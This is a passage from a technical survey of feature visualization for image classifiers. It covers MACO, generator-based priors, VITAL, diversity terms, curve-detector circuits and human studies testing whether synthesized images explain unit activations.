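A linear unit shows what the constraint does. If its filter has magnitude $|w_f|$ and phase $\theta_f$ at frequency $f$, the activation is proportional to

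$$\sum_f r_f \, |w_f| \cos(\varphi_f - \theta_f)$$

The activation is largest when every phase matches the filter's own. The MACO image therefore shows where the filter's waves line up, but not their relative strength. The image for a unit that responds only to fine stripes would still be full of coarse shapes, because MACO fixes every wave at its usual strength. Where $|w_f|$ is zero, the phase has no effect on the activation and stays at its random starting value.

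An image with a natural spectrum can also contain adversarial patterns, since changes too faint to see could make AlexNet misclassify photographs. MACO therefore still needs transformations. It crops the image at random, to about a quarter of its size on average, and adds random noise of up to 0.1 to every pixel. The search takes 256 steps.

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the 2017 method, using ten of Lucid's transformations for the latter, on 500 class images for each of three networks. FlexiViT is a transformer that accepts patches of different sizes, and ResNetV2 is a deep convolutional network. The first score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from real photographs, where lower is better. The second is the range of accuracies with which six other classifiers recognized the intended class:

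| Network | FID, MACO | FID, 2017 method | Recognized, MACO | Recognized, 2017 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 231 | 250 | 64–96% | 25–61% |
| ViT | 242 | 258 | 48–84% | 25–62% |
| ResNetV2 | 313 | 318 | 82–97% | 20–64% |

MACO was better in every comparison, but the difference in FID was small, especially for ResNetV2. The recognition rates differed much more. These rates show that the images contain features that other networks share, although Santurkar and colleagues had warned that other classifiers also tend to label adversarial images confidently.

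MACO's results on FlexiViT also depended on its transformations. Without the cropping and noise, its FID rose from about 208 to 325, slightly worse than the 313 that the 2017 method scored without transformations. The average logit rose too, from 5.1 to 11.7, so the less natural images excited the unit more. The natural spectrum by itself did little to improve realism as measured by FID.

Fel and colleagues also ran a test with 174 people. Each participant saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and had to choose the one that would activate an output unit more strongly. People who had seen MACO images of the unit chose correctly more often than those who had seen images from the 2017 method. Those who had seen the 2017 images did not do significantly better than people who had seen no synthesized images. The transformer was harder to predict than either of the two convolutional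 networks.

MACO can also show which parts of its image matter. It averages the pixel gradients over the whole search and makes regions with small gradients transparent. "Differentiable Image Parameterizations" had done something similar by optimizing the transparency along with the colours. At each step, it placed the image on a new random background and multiplied the activation by the average transparency. The background could then show through wherever the activation didn't depend on a particular pattern. MACO's version needs less extra computation because the search already computes the gradients.

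The researchers acknowledged that a realistic image isn't necessarily a good explanation. Some features, including spurious ones that a network shouldn't rely on, may be visible only in an image with an unnatural spectrum, which MACO can't produce.

### Transformers, sparse features and diffusion models

Researchers still use the 2017 method, often with only small changes. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) applies the method's Fourier and colour coordinates and random transformations to networks assembled from interchangeable modules, with a learning rate of 0.001. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2026) uses the scaled Fourier transform and the sigmoid, but makes the exponent of the frequency decay adjustable. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) uses Adam to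 optimize the Fourier coefficients of pictures that a model of brain scans predicts will excite a chosen region of a person's brain.

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* ran 1,000 steps on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. A transformer has no convolutional channels, so the researchers chose one entry of the vector that represents each patch and combined its values over all patches. For the class "ladybug", all four networks produced red and black spots. The smallest network, MobileNet, tended to repeat whole insects, and the transformer's images were more diffuse.

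The paper says that optimizing in the frequency domain suppresses the noise, but its published algorithm omits the scale $s$ and takes plain gradient steps. As explained above, these steps change the image exactly as steps in pixel space would, apart from their size. Unless the code includes a scale or an optimizer such as Adam, any improvement over pixel space must have come from the random transformations.

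Many recent studies visualize directions in a layer rather than single channels. *Probing the Probes* (2025) examines concept activation vectors, which are directions that stand for a concept such as "boat". It used Lucent's default transformations to find images whose activations point in the same direction as the vector:

$$\arg\max_x \; \frac{f(x) \cdot v}{\|f(x)\|}$$

where $f(x)$ is the layer's activations and $v$ is the concept's vector. Dividing by the norm means that the search can't succeed just by making every activation larger. The resulting images agreed with the photographs that best matched each vector.

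A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to represent a layer's activations using only a few features at a time from a large collection, provides another set of directions. The hope is that each feature will have a single meaning. *SALVE* (2025) visualizes such features by starting from random noise in pixel space and using an L2 penalty, total variation and random transformations. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one set of features for several networks, then uses MACO to make an image of the same feature for each network, so that viewers can compare how the networks represent it.

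Szokalski and Modrzejewski applied the method to Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates a compressed form of a picture, the latent, and then decodes it into pixels. They optimized the latent directly because passing gradients through the decoder was about ten times slower and would have added checkerboard patterns. Dividing the gradient by frequency improved the images for four of six ordinary channels and two of six sparse-autoencoder features. It made one channel's image worse and had no clear effect on the other five.

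One sparse-autoencoder feature responded to photographs and paintings with little in common. Its synthesized images consistently showed strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, and the dataset examples also shared that diagonal composition. The strongest synthesized image activated the feature at 10.6, while the maximum in normal use was 3 to 4. Most images synthesized for ordinary channels were hard to interpret, although they too reached activations far above the normal range. Szokalski and Modrzejewski had to judge all of these results by eye, as Olah and colleagues had in 2017.

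## Priors taken from real images

Hand-written priors contain very little information about objects. MACO takes its spectrum from photographs, but a spectrum doesn't describe features such as beaks or wheels. From 2015 on, researchers took more from real images, using patches of photographs, averages of similar photographs, and eventually networks trained to generate images. The pictures became more realistic, but it became harder to tell which parts came from the network under study.

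### Patches with natural colours

Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, wanted to correct the unnatural colours of earlier images, and first showed why they occurred. Using Mahendran and Vedaldi's method, they reconstructed a photograph from its code in AlexNet's last pooling layer, but started each search from the photograph with its red, green and blue channels shuffled. The six reconstructions looked like pop art, each in different colours, yet their codes differed from the photograph's by less than 1%. The overall colouring hardly affects that layer, so matching the code alone does not lead the search to natural colours.

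Their remedy adds a third penalty to the usual ones on pixel values and on differences between neighbours:

$$\sum_p \bigl\| \tilde{I}_p - \tilde{D}_p \bigr\|^2$$

Here $I_p$ is the patch of the current image at position $p$, and $D_p$ is the most similar patch in a database of photographs. The tildes mean that the patches are normalized to remove overall brightness and contrast before they are compared. The program finds the best match for every position, holds those matches fixed while it improves the image, and then repeats the search.

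On 100 ImageNet photographs, the patch penalty reduced the relative pixel error of the reconstructions to 0.32. Mahendran and Vedaldi's method had an error of 0.51 when it started from noise and 0.45 when it started from the same patches. Wei and colleagues compared only reconstructions whose codes closely matched those of the original photographs, so AlexNet responded to all three kinds in nearly the same way. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from the database.

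A class image has no original to compare with, and its patches came from photographs of the same class. If the image for "orange" is orange, that is weak evidence that the network has learned the colour, because the colour could have come from the patches.

The layout of the images is better evidence, because the penalty ignores where in a photograph a patch came from. Wei and colleagues restricted the search to one region of the last pooling grid at a time. Every region produced a dog's head for "terrier", but for "monastery" the top produced domes, the middle windows and the bottom doors. They also fixed which ReLUs in the fully connected layers were active, which gave images of the same class in different poses, scales or colours. Simonyan's method restricts neither the region nor the ReLUs, and Wei and colleagues thought this was why its images mix parts of different objects.

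### Starting from an average photograph

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, also suspected that the scattered fragments in class images came from mixing. Bell peppers may be red or green, whole or cut, alone or in piles. If nothing tells the search which kind to draw, different areas of the image may develop toward different kinds, which the paper calls facets. The method gives each facet its own starting image:

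1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class through CaffeNet and record the 4,096 activations of its second fully connected layer.
2. Reduce each set of activations to 50 numbers and then to two, keeping similar photographs close together.
3. Divide the photographs into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster.
5. Start activation maximization from this blurry average, with total variation and jitter as priors.

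For "movie theater", the method produced rows of seats in front of a stage and the outside of the building by day and night. For "bow tie", it produced ties on people and on cats. Some images for "grocery store" showed rows of fruit, and CaffeNet was more confident that they belonged to "custard apple" or "fig" than to "grocery store".

The photographs affect only the starting point here, and the search can move away from it. Some clusters of images that activated the "ostrich" unit contained other birds, or mostly wild dogs, cows and giraffes, but searches that started from their averages still produced ostriches. A search that started from a stuffed pepper produced a whole one. For one unit in an earlier layer, the search produced something like a turtle with goggles whether it started from faces or from automobiles.

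Background colours and general layout usually survived optimization, so they may only be left over from the average image. The objects are better evidence about the network, especially when they replace something else in that image. The number of facets is not evidence about the network, since Nguyen and colleagues set it to ten by hand. *Feature Visualization* describes the method's success as limited.

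### Searching a generator's codes

The next method optimized a code instead of the pixels. A code is a short list of numbers that a network called a generator turns into an image. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) used a generator that Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the 4,096 activations of CaffeNet's first fully connected layer.

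Training rewarded this generator for matching the original image's pixels and its features in CaffeNet, and for fooling a discriminator, a second network that learned to distinguish generated images from real ones. A generator and discriminator trained against each other form a generative adversarial network, or GAN. The discriminator keeps the generator's output from becoming blurry.

For visualization, the weights of both the generator and the target network stay fixed:

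1. The program starts with a random code $y$.
2. The generator turns the code into an image $G(y)$.
3. The target network processes the image, and the program reads the activation $a$ of the chosen unit.
4. Backpropagation carries the gradient from the unit to the pixels and on through the generator to the code.
5. The program changes the code slightly and returns to step 2.

The search looks for

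$$\arg\max_y \bigl( a(G(y)) - \lambda \|y\| \bigr)$$

with a small $\lambda$ of 0.005. The program also clips each number in the code to between zero and three standard deviations of its usual values, which improved the images substantially.

One number in the code can affect the whole image, so a single optimization step can move or enlarge an object. When Nguyen and colleagues tried generators that used codes from convolutional layers, the images contained fragments again. They suggested that each number in such a code controls only a small area, so nothing in the code determines whether the image contains one robin or four.

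Searching over codes resembles the change of coordinates in the 2017 method. But unlike Fourier coordinates, which can represent any image, codes limit the images the search can reach, because a code has only 4,096 numbers and a 227 × 227 colour image has 154,587 values.

Suppose a generator with a one-number code $y$ draws the two-pixel image $(y, y)$, so both pixels are always equal. Among all images of norm 10, the highest activation for the earlier linear unit with weights (3, 4) is 50. The generator's best image of that norm is about (7.1, 7.1), which gives an activation of 49.5. A unit with weights (4, −3) also reaches 50, at (8, −6), but the generator's best image for it is again (7.1, 7.1), which gives an activation of only 7.1. The two units detect different patterns but get the same picture, and only the activations show that it is wrong for the second unit.

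### Testing the generator on other networks

Nguyen and colleagues tested the generator on networks that had played no part in its training. It worked well for an AlexNet trained to classify 205 types of place, although the generator had been trained only on ImageNet photographs, which mostly show objects. It produced recognizable but less sharp images for a modified CaffeNet that classified video frames into 101 human activities.

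The images were also worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet. Either the generator suits networks similar to CaffeNet, or gradients pass less well through deeper networks. Either way, a poor image for ResNet-50 doesn't mean that the network has learned less.

For hidden units, the generator's images mostly showed the same features as those from multifaceted visualization, with more realistic colours and textures. But the generator rendered human and animal faces badly, so its image for a face detector could be misleading.

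Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether the images show what most strongly activates the neurons or reflect the prior's bias. They trained three new networks, each on 1,000 classes of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 1,000 classes of altered copies. They made the copies by rearranging the quarters of each photograph for one network, reordering the colour channels for another, and blurring the photographs for the third.

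The same generator produced normal-looking images for the ordinary classes, but cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out details for the altered classes. Its training had never rewarded these properties, so they must have come from the networks.

The images for "school bus" tended to show only part of a bus or a bus off to one side, and only 2% of the training photographs for that class showed the standard view of a whole bus. In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues moved these standard views into a class of their own, did the same for four other classes, and trained a network on the resulting 1,005 classes. The unit for the new school bus class produced images of whole buses with wheels and windows.

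Changing the network while keeping the generator fixed is a good way to separate their contributions. The results show that a network can override the generator's biases when its training favours different images. They don't show what happens when the network responds about equally to several versions of an image. If six colourings of a photograph produce nearly the same activations, as they did for Wei, a generator trained on photographs will probably produce the natural one, and the viewer can't see that the network responded almost as strongly to the others.

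### Sampling from a prior times a class probability

The deep generator method gave little variety. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it kept drawing a close-up of a single plant against a green background, which is also what the most strongly activating photographs show. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, addressed this by treating the search as sampling. They wanted images $x$ of class $c$ to appear with probability

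$$p(x \mid c) \propto p(x) \, p(c \mid x)$$

The first factor, the prior, is how common such an image is in general. The second is the probability that the classifier assigns to the class. Each step of the sampler adds three terms to the current image:

$$\Delta x = \alpha \, \nabla \log p(x) + \beta \, \nabla \log p(c \mid x) + \text{noise}$$

Here $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The first term moves the image toward ordinary images of any kind, the second moves it toward the class, and the noise keeps the sampler from settling on one image. Plain activation maximization of the log probability has only the second term.

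Nobody has a formula for $p(x)$, but a denoising autoencoder supplies its gradient. This is a network trained to remove Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ from its input. If $R(x)$ is the cleaned-up version of $x$, then for small $\sigma$

$$\nabla \log p(x) \approx \frac{R(x) - x}{\sigma^2}$$

For example, suppose the data are single numbers from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 100, and the noise has variance 1. For an input of 10, the best guess at the clean value is about 9.9, since values near zero are more common. The difference is about −0.1, which is also the slope of the log probability at 10.

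An autoencoder for pixels modelled photographs poorly, and sampling with it moved slowly between different images, so Nguyen and colleagues sampled codes for a generator instead. Adding a separate autoencoder for the codes helped little. The best version used the generator itself as part of the autoencoder. The generator produced an image from a code, and CaffeNet's early layers turned the image back into a code. This made the images more varied and closer to a random selection of photographs from the class.

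The prior term had a weight of 0.00001, compared with 1 for the class term, and the noise had a standard deviation of 10⁻¹⁷. With these settings, the procedure was closer to an optimization that weakly favored ordinary codes than to strict sampling.

The method has this name because researchers can swap the classifier without retraining the generator. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier with a network that writes captions and searched for images that would produce a given sentence. This often worked, but it failed for subjects such as "people" and "giraffe", which were not classes in the generator's training data. Some results were unrecognizable images with high-scoring captions, so even this prior did not exclude fooling images.

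For a hidden AlexNet unit that Yosinski and colleagues had identified as a face detector, the method produced images of human faces, dogs' faces and things that barely resembled faces, such as the windows of a house. These images show more of what activates the unit than a single optimal image could.

In the earlier example of the jaguar's spots, suppose a classifier gives "jaguar" a probability of 0.99 for a patch of spotted fur and 0.9 for a whole jaguar, and whole jaguars are 1,000 times as common as isolated patches of fur. A perfect sampler from this product of probabilities would draw about 900 whole jaguars for every patch. The samples would correctly show which natural images the classifier classifies as jaguars, but someone who used them to infer which features it responds to would wrongly conclude that it needs legs and a head.

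### Matching activations instead of maximizing them

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) looks for an image whose activations in each channel have the same distribution as those of real photographs, instead of one that produces a high activation. To visualize a class, it uses 50 random training images of that class as the reference. To visualize a hidden neuron, it uses the 50 image patches that activate the neuron most.

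The comparison matches activations by rank. Suppose a channel has the activations (9, 1, 8, 7) at four positions of the current image, and the sorted activations of the reference photographs average (0, 1, 2, 6). The targets for 9, 8, 7 and 1 are then 6, 2, 1 and 0. The loss is the mean squared difference, here 20.5, and the program changes the image to reduce it. The loss therefore penalizes a motif that appears once in a typical photograph but three times in the synthesized image, which counteracts the repeated fragments of earlier methods.

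Sorting discards the positions, which may be why Görgün and colleagues found that the method does poorly on objects with complicated spatial arrangements, such as ambulances. Some of the animals it generates also have unrealistic structure.

For hidden neurons, the method multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributes to the neuron under study. Grass may often appear behind animals' ears, but it contributes little to an ear detector, so it mostly disappears from the image.

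The class images normally omit these scores. When Görgün and colleagues included them for the mushroom "agaric", only the cap and the colour of its spores remained. They describe the choice as a trade-off between images that are easier for people to interpret and images more faithful to the network's reasoning.

They generated images for the ImageNet classes and measured how often ResNet-50 itself recognized the intended class. They also used CLIP, a separate network trained to match pictures with text, and the FID from real photographs (lower is better):

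| Images | Recognized by ResNet-50 | Recognized by CLIP | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 59 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 36 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 361 |
| 2017 Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422 |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – |

DeepInversion is an earlier method that raises the class logit and also matches statistics of the network's features.

ResNet-50 failed to recognize most of the images MACO had made from it, even though MACO had optimized them to raise ResNet-50's logits. Görgün and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant features in the images. For a Maltese dog, ResNet-50's top predictions were "silky terrier" and "coral reef". The settings may also have contributed, since MACO raises the logit on random crops but the test used the whole image. Fel and colleagues had reported much higher recognition rates for MACO with other networks.

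### Is success partly automatic?

VITAL's score on ResNet-50 follows almost directly from its objective. ResNet-50 averages each channel of its last block over all positions and computes the logits as weighted sums of these averages. If an image matched the reference distributions exactly, each of its channel averages would equal the mean for that channel across the 50 photographs, and each of its logits would equal the photographs' mean logit for that class. ResNet-50 would then classify the image correctly as long as the correct class had the highest mean logit.

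Unless the researcher adds relevance scores, the class affects the search only through the choice of photographs, so changing the class unit's weights would not change the picture.

Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that FID is "aligned with our objective", but consider the gap to other methods substantial. They used CLIP because it is independent of the network they visualized. They also varied the references to check that the method doesn't depend on particular photographs:

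| Reference photographs | Recognized by ResNet-50 | Recognized by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 50 training images | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| 5 training images | 99.5% | 57.6% |
| Test images | 99.3% | 61.6% |
| With 5 images from outside the class | 100.0% | 61.0% |
| With 20 images from outside the class | 99.9% | 47.3% |

These results show that the method needs few photographs and still works when some are wrong, but they don't remove the circularity. Although CLIP is independent of ResNet-50, the images imitate photographs of the class that CLIP has to identify. Recognition fell as photographs from other classes were mixed in, and the images became incoherent when the references had no connection with the class. For one vision transformer, CLIP recognized VITAL's images more often than real photographs (68.2% compared with 64.8%), so a high score can mean only that an image is very typical of its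 class.

A stricter test would keep the photographs fixed and change what the network has learned, as Nguyen and colleagues did using classes of cut-up and recoloured images.

The evidence for hidden neurons is somewhat stronger because relevance scores connect the search to the neuron. VITAL's images activated the neuron more strongly than one of its 50 most activating photographs in about 56% of comparisons, while MACO's did so in about 26%.

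Görgün and colleagues also asked 58 people to judge the images in three tasks. In the first, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well images matched a class name. In the second, they rated how well images of a hidden neuron matched photographs that strongly activate it. VITAL's images received far more scores of 4 and 5 in both tasks. In the third, participants described an unlabeled image in a few words. A language model measured how close each description was to the true class name, and VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of MACO or DeepInversion.

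The third task is the most convincing evidence that people can recognize the images, because it gave them no clues to the answer. But images that resemble photographs have an advantage in all three tasks, and VITAL's images get that resemblance from its reference images.

In a second study, 42 people predicted which of two partly covered photographs would activate a unit more, as in the test of MACO. For hidden neurons, 95.2% of answers were correct with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the Fourier method. For class units, 100% were correct with VITAL and DeepInversion, 92.9% with MACO and 90.5% with the Fourier method. Predicting activations tests understanding better than judging resemblance does, but this study covered only four class units and nine hidden neurons, and people did well with every method.

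### The case for weak priors and the case for strong ones

Researchers who favour weak priors want the picture to show what causes a neuron to respond. *Feature Visualization* argues that optimization is useful because it separates these causes from things that merely tend to appear alongside them. It adds that with a strong enough learned prior, optimization becomes similar to searching a dataset, and a viewer may be unable to tell what came from the prior. Fel and colleagues therefore present MACO's lack of a parametric image model as an advantage. Görgün and colleagues make the same objection to generators, although their own method depends on photographs for every image.

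Those who favour strong priors reply that an unreadable picture explains nothing. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues point out that hand-written priors match only the local statistics of photographs, which may be why the pieces of pepper stay scattered. They compare a good generator to a painter who can portray whatever the network has learned, recognizable or not. They concede that a powerful prior is more likely to produce misleading images, but cite the cut-up, recoloured and blurred classes as evidence that their own prior can depict unrealistic things.

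A weak prior also biases the result. Blur, for instance, makes every unit appear to respond most to soft shapes, just as a generator makes every unit appear to respond most to photographs. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that manually designed constraints, including those in the 2017 method, MACO and VITAL, may introduce external biases, and proposes EnergyDPS as a replacement.

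Whichever prior was used, a test on photographs can sometimes show whether the network or the prior is responsible for what appears in a synthesized image. Nguyen and colleagues used a generator to find images that a captioning network would caption "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches without birds. The generator might have failed to draw the birds, so they used image-editing software to remove the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch. The network's caption for the edited photograph still included a bird.

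## Checks against photographs, people and recorded neurons

Nguyen and colleagues checked a synthesized image against evidence from outside the search by editing the bird out of a photograph. The most common check of this kind compares the synthesized image with dataset examples, the real images that activate the same unit most strongly. Researchers have also measured whether synthesized images help people predict a unit's behaviour and whether they excite neurons in living animals.

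### Causes and correlates

Dataset examples are certain to be natural images, and finding them requires neither gradients nor an image prior. But things in photographs occur together. If a unit detects a dog's eyes, the photographs that activate it most will show whole faces, and nobody can tell from them whether the rest of the face matters. Optimization can produce an image of the eyes alone, so *Feature Visualization* claims that it separates causes from correlates. Optimization can also show things that a fixed collection of photographs can't, such as how an image would have to change to activate a second unit as well.

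Olah and colleagues acknowledged that dataset examples have a big advantage in variety. They can show many different things that activate a unit, whether weakly, moderately or very strongly. A search usually returns one extreme image. The earlier two-pixel unit responded equally to (6, 8) and (−6, −8), but a single search could find only one.

### Several images of one unit

To get more variety, Olah and colleagues optimized several images of a unit at once and added a diversity term that rewards them for being different. They borrowed the measure of difference from style transfer. For each image, the program computes the Gram matrix $G$ of a layer:

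$$G_{i,j} = \sum_{x,y} h_i(x,y) \, h_j(x,y)$$

Here $h_i(x,y)$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $(x,y)$. An entry is large when two channels respond strongly at the same positions. The diversity term compares the matrices of every pair of images, $m$ and $n$:

$$C_{\text{diversity}} = -\sum_{m} \sum_{n \neq m} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_m) \cdot \mathrm{vec}(G_n)}{\|\mathrm{vec}(G_m)\| \, \|\mathrm{vec}(G_n)\|}$$

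The notation vec turns a matrix into one long list of its entries. Each fraction is the cosine of the angle between two such lists, which is 1 when the lists are proportional. The search maximizes this term together with the unit's activation in every image.

For example, suppose a layer has two channels and two positions. In the first image, channel 1 has the activations (2, 0) and channel 2 has (0, 1), so the entries of $G$ are 4, 0, 0 and 1. If a second image swaps the two positions, its Gram matrix is the same and the cosine is 1. If a third image activates channel 1 at strength 1 and channel 2 at strength 2, at separate positions, the entries become 1, 0, 0 and 4, and the cosine falls to 8/17, or about 0.47. Moving a motif therefore brings no reward. To lower the cosine, the images have to contain different features, or the same features in different proportions or combinations.

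For example, the single optimized image for one channel midway through GoogLeNet contained two eyes and edges that curved downward, which suggested that the channel detected the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had edges that curved upward, but all had the texture of fur, which suggested that the channel detected fur instead. The dataset examples broadly confirmed this, and one of them was a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The single optimized image was therefore misleading in the way that optimization is supposed to prevent, because it included eyes that were not needed to activate the channel.

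Olah and colleagues found that the diversity term sometimes added unrelated details, including eyes, so an eye in one of several images is weak evidence that the unit responds to eyes. The images may also differ in ways that don't match natural categories. For a channel that responded to balls, the method produced several types of ball but did not cleanly separate footballs from golf balls or tennis balls. Clustering photographs first, as in multifaceted visualization, may divide a unit's responses more naturally, although it can reveal only the kinds of image in the dataset.

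### Units with mixed meanings

Some channels, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to more than one kind of subject. Optimizing several images for one channel in a later layer of GoogLeNet produced cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. A single optimized image could easily have shown only one of these subjects, giving a viewer no reason to suspect the others.

Olah and colleagues concluded that individual neurons "are not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network. The alternative is to study directions, which are weighted combinations of channels. A search can maximize a direction as easily as a single channel, but it doesn't identify which directions are worth examining. Szegedy and colleagues had found that random directions seemed as meaningful as single units, but Bau, Zhou and others later found that single units were interpretable more often than random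 directions. In Olah and colleagues' experience, which fell between these two findings, random directions often looked interpretable, but less often than single channels did.

### Ten curve detectors

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) made the most thorough comparison of synthesized images with other evidence. They spent months studying ten channels in an early layer of GoogLeNet and argued that each detects curves of a particular orientation.

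The researchers began with feature visualization. Every optimized image of these channels showed a curve, even when the optimization included a diversity term, which is good evidence that the channels have no second, equally preferred subject. But they pointed out that an image of the strongest possible stimulus might not represent a channel's ordinary behaviour, because the channel could respond most to curves and still respond weakly to something unrelated. They therefore examined one of the ten channels across its whole range of activations.

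That channel was active in about 11% of cases. The image patches that activated it most contained curves like those in the synthesized images. Curves that were too flat or slightly rotated activated it less. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines or patches without arcs, and the most negative values, measured before the ReLU, came from curves rotated more than 45° away. Many of the strongest examples were clocks, so the channel might have been responding to something correlated with curves rather than to the curves themselves. To check, Cammarata and colleagues multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight in the channel's sum, then synthesized an image of the features that contributed most. These images showed the curves within the photographs.

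Cammarata also labelled more than 800 patches by hand without seeing their activations. The four labels (curve, imperfect curve, unrelated and opposing curve) corresponded well to different levels of activation. But strong activations are so rare that most patches with curves apparently produced a weak response or none. The researchers thought labelling errors explained at least part of this.

They also measured how much each kind of patch contributes to the channel's total output, which reflects both how often and how strongly the channel responds. For example, if a channel outputs 1 for each of 90 patches and 30 for each of ten others, the ten contribute 300 of the total of 390. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the curve detector's output. The researchers attributed the rest to noisy images and to curves too subtle for a person to notice, some of which became visible in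 the synthesized contribution images. Those images were also made by activation maximization, so they can't settle doubts about that method.

The drawn stimuli provide more independent evidence, because no search produced them. Cammarata and colleagues drew simple curves and varied their orientation and radius. The most effective curves raised the activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset, and they had nearly the same orientation and curvature as the synthesized images. Changes in colour and brightness had little effect. When the researchers drew angles and gradually rounded them, the response grew. Some barely perceptible changes in a drawn curve altered the activation by several standard deviations, a weakness that the synthesized images had not shown.

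In the synthesized images, short lines stick out at right angles from the curves. The researchers call this effect combing, and its cause is unknown. It may come from the spokes of wheels and the marks on clock faces, or it may be a by-product of how the network builds a curve detector out of simpler units. Combing also appears in other networks, including ones trained on photographs of places, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one search or one set of weights.

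### From single units to circuits

*Curve Detectors* belongs to a series of articles on circuits, groups of connected units that together carry out a computation. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that researchers can find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between neurons. A weight of 0.3 between two channels is hard to interpret without evidence of what each channel detects, for example that the first detects short arcs and the second detects long curves at the same orientation. Feature visualization gives each channel a provisional label, which researchers can then test by examining the weights.

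In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out the curve detectors' algorithm from GoogLeNet's weights and rebuilt it as an artificial network that people can interpret. This is a much more demanding test than visual agreement, since a wrong account of the channels would be unlikely to yield a working replacement.

Curve detectors are relatively easy to check because they lie only a few layers from the pixels and researchers can draw as many curves as they like, whereas they cannot draw every variation of a dog's head. Even one layer later, interpreting a unit takes judgment. One channel there seemed to detect upward-facing curves, with puzzling responses at two other angles, until its dataset examples showed the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. Cammarata and colleagues still maintained that synthesized images and dataset examples together usually reveal a unit's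 main function at a glance.

### Predicting which photograph excites a unit

If a picture explains a unit, someone who has seen it should be better at predicting the unit's responses. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with GoogLeNet's channels and images made by the 2017 method. Participants saw reference images for a channel, nine that activated it strongly and nine that activated it as little as possible. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more, a choice they would get right 50% of the time by guessing. Both photographs came from the ImageNet validation set, one from those that activated the channel most and the other from those that activated it least.

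In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 channels. They answered 82% of trials correctly with synthesized references, 92% with natural ones, and close to chance with none. They were also more confident with natural references than with synthesized ones and, on correct trials, answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

The gap is larger than it may look. Suppose a participant knows the answer in a share $k$ of the trials and guesses in the rest. Half the guesses will be right, so the accuracy is

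$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{which gives} \quad k = 2p - 1$$

Under this simple model, participants knew the answer in 64% of trials with synthesized references and 84% with natural ones, so they had to guess more than twice as often with synthesized images.

A second experiment used 80 channels and 23 participants, ten of them experts, and varied the number of references:

| References shown | Synthesized | Natural |
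|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
| One strong image only | 64% | 73% |

The single-image case matters because many publications show only one picture per unit. Borowski and colleagues also compared randomly selected channels with channels chosen because their visualizations looked interpretable. The chosen channels gave slightly better results, but the difference was not significant. Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthesized images were, and some found them exhausting to interpret.

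These results show that synthesized images contain useful information, but less than photographs do. Both accuracies are probably close to the upper limit for this kind of task, because the researchers chose photographs from opposite ends of the activation range.

One objection is that natural references had an unfair advantage, because the photographs to be judged were also natural. Borowski and colleagues replied that people mainly want explanations of how a network behaves on natural images. They added that supporters of feature visualization had called its independence from natural images an advantage, supposedly because it shows more precisely what a unit detects. If so, the synthetic images should help people make predictions about photographs.

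The objection does raise doubt about what participants learned. Two photographs of dogs on grass resemble each other in many ways, so someone could match them without knowing whether the channel responds to the dog or the grass. Borowski's experiment can't show whether participants identified what the channel responds to or only something that tends to appear with it.

### Predicting the effect of covering a patch

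The same group removed that ambiguity in its next experiment, reported in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). The researchers made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel and covered a square of 90 × 90 pixels in each. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. Both copies showed the same scene, so general resemblance to the references was of little use, and participants had to work out which part of the scene mattered.

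The main experiment covered 18 channels of GoogLeNet, and 50 crowd workers took part in each of five conditions. Four groups saw different sets of nine references and the fifth saw none:

| References | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| Synthesized images | 67% |
| Natural images, a mixture, or photographs blurred outside one important patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

All the references helped, but synthesized images had no significant advantage over the others. This contradicts the expectation that optimization would help people understand causes better. By the earlier formula, participants knew the answer in about 34% of trials with synthesized images and 20% without references.

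People can do better than chance without references because some parts of a photograph are more likely to matter than others. A rule that always kept the most prominent object visible scored about 63%, as did a rule that kept the more varied region visible. People who looked at nine synthesized images scored only about four percentage points higher than these simple rules.

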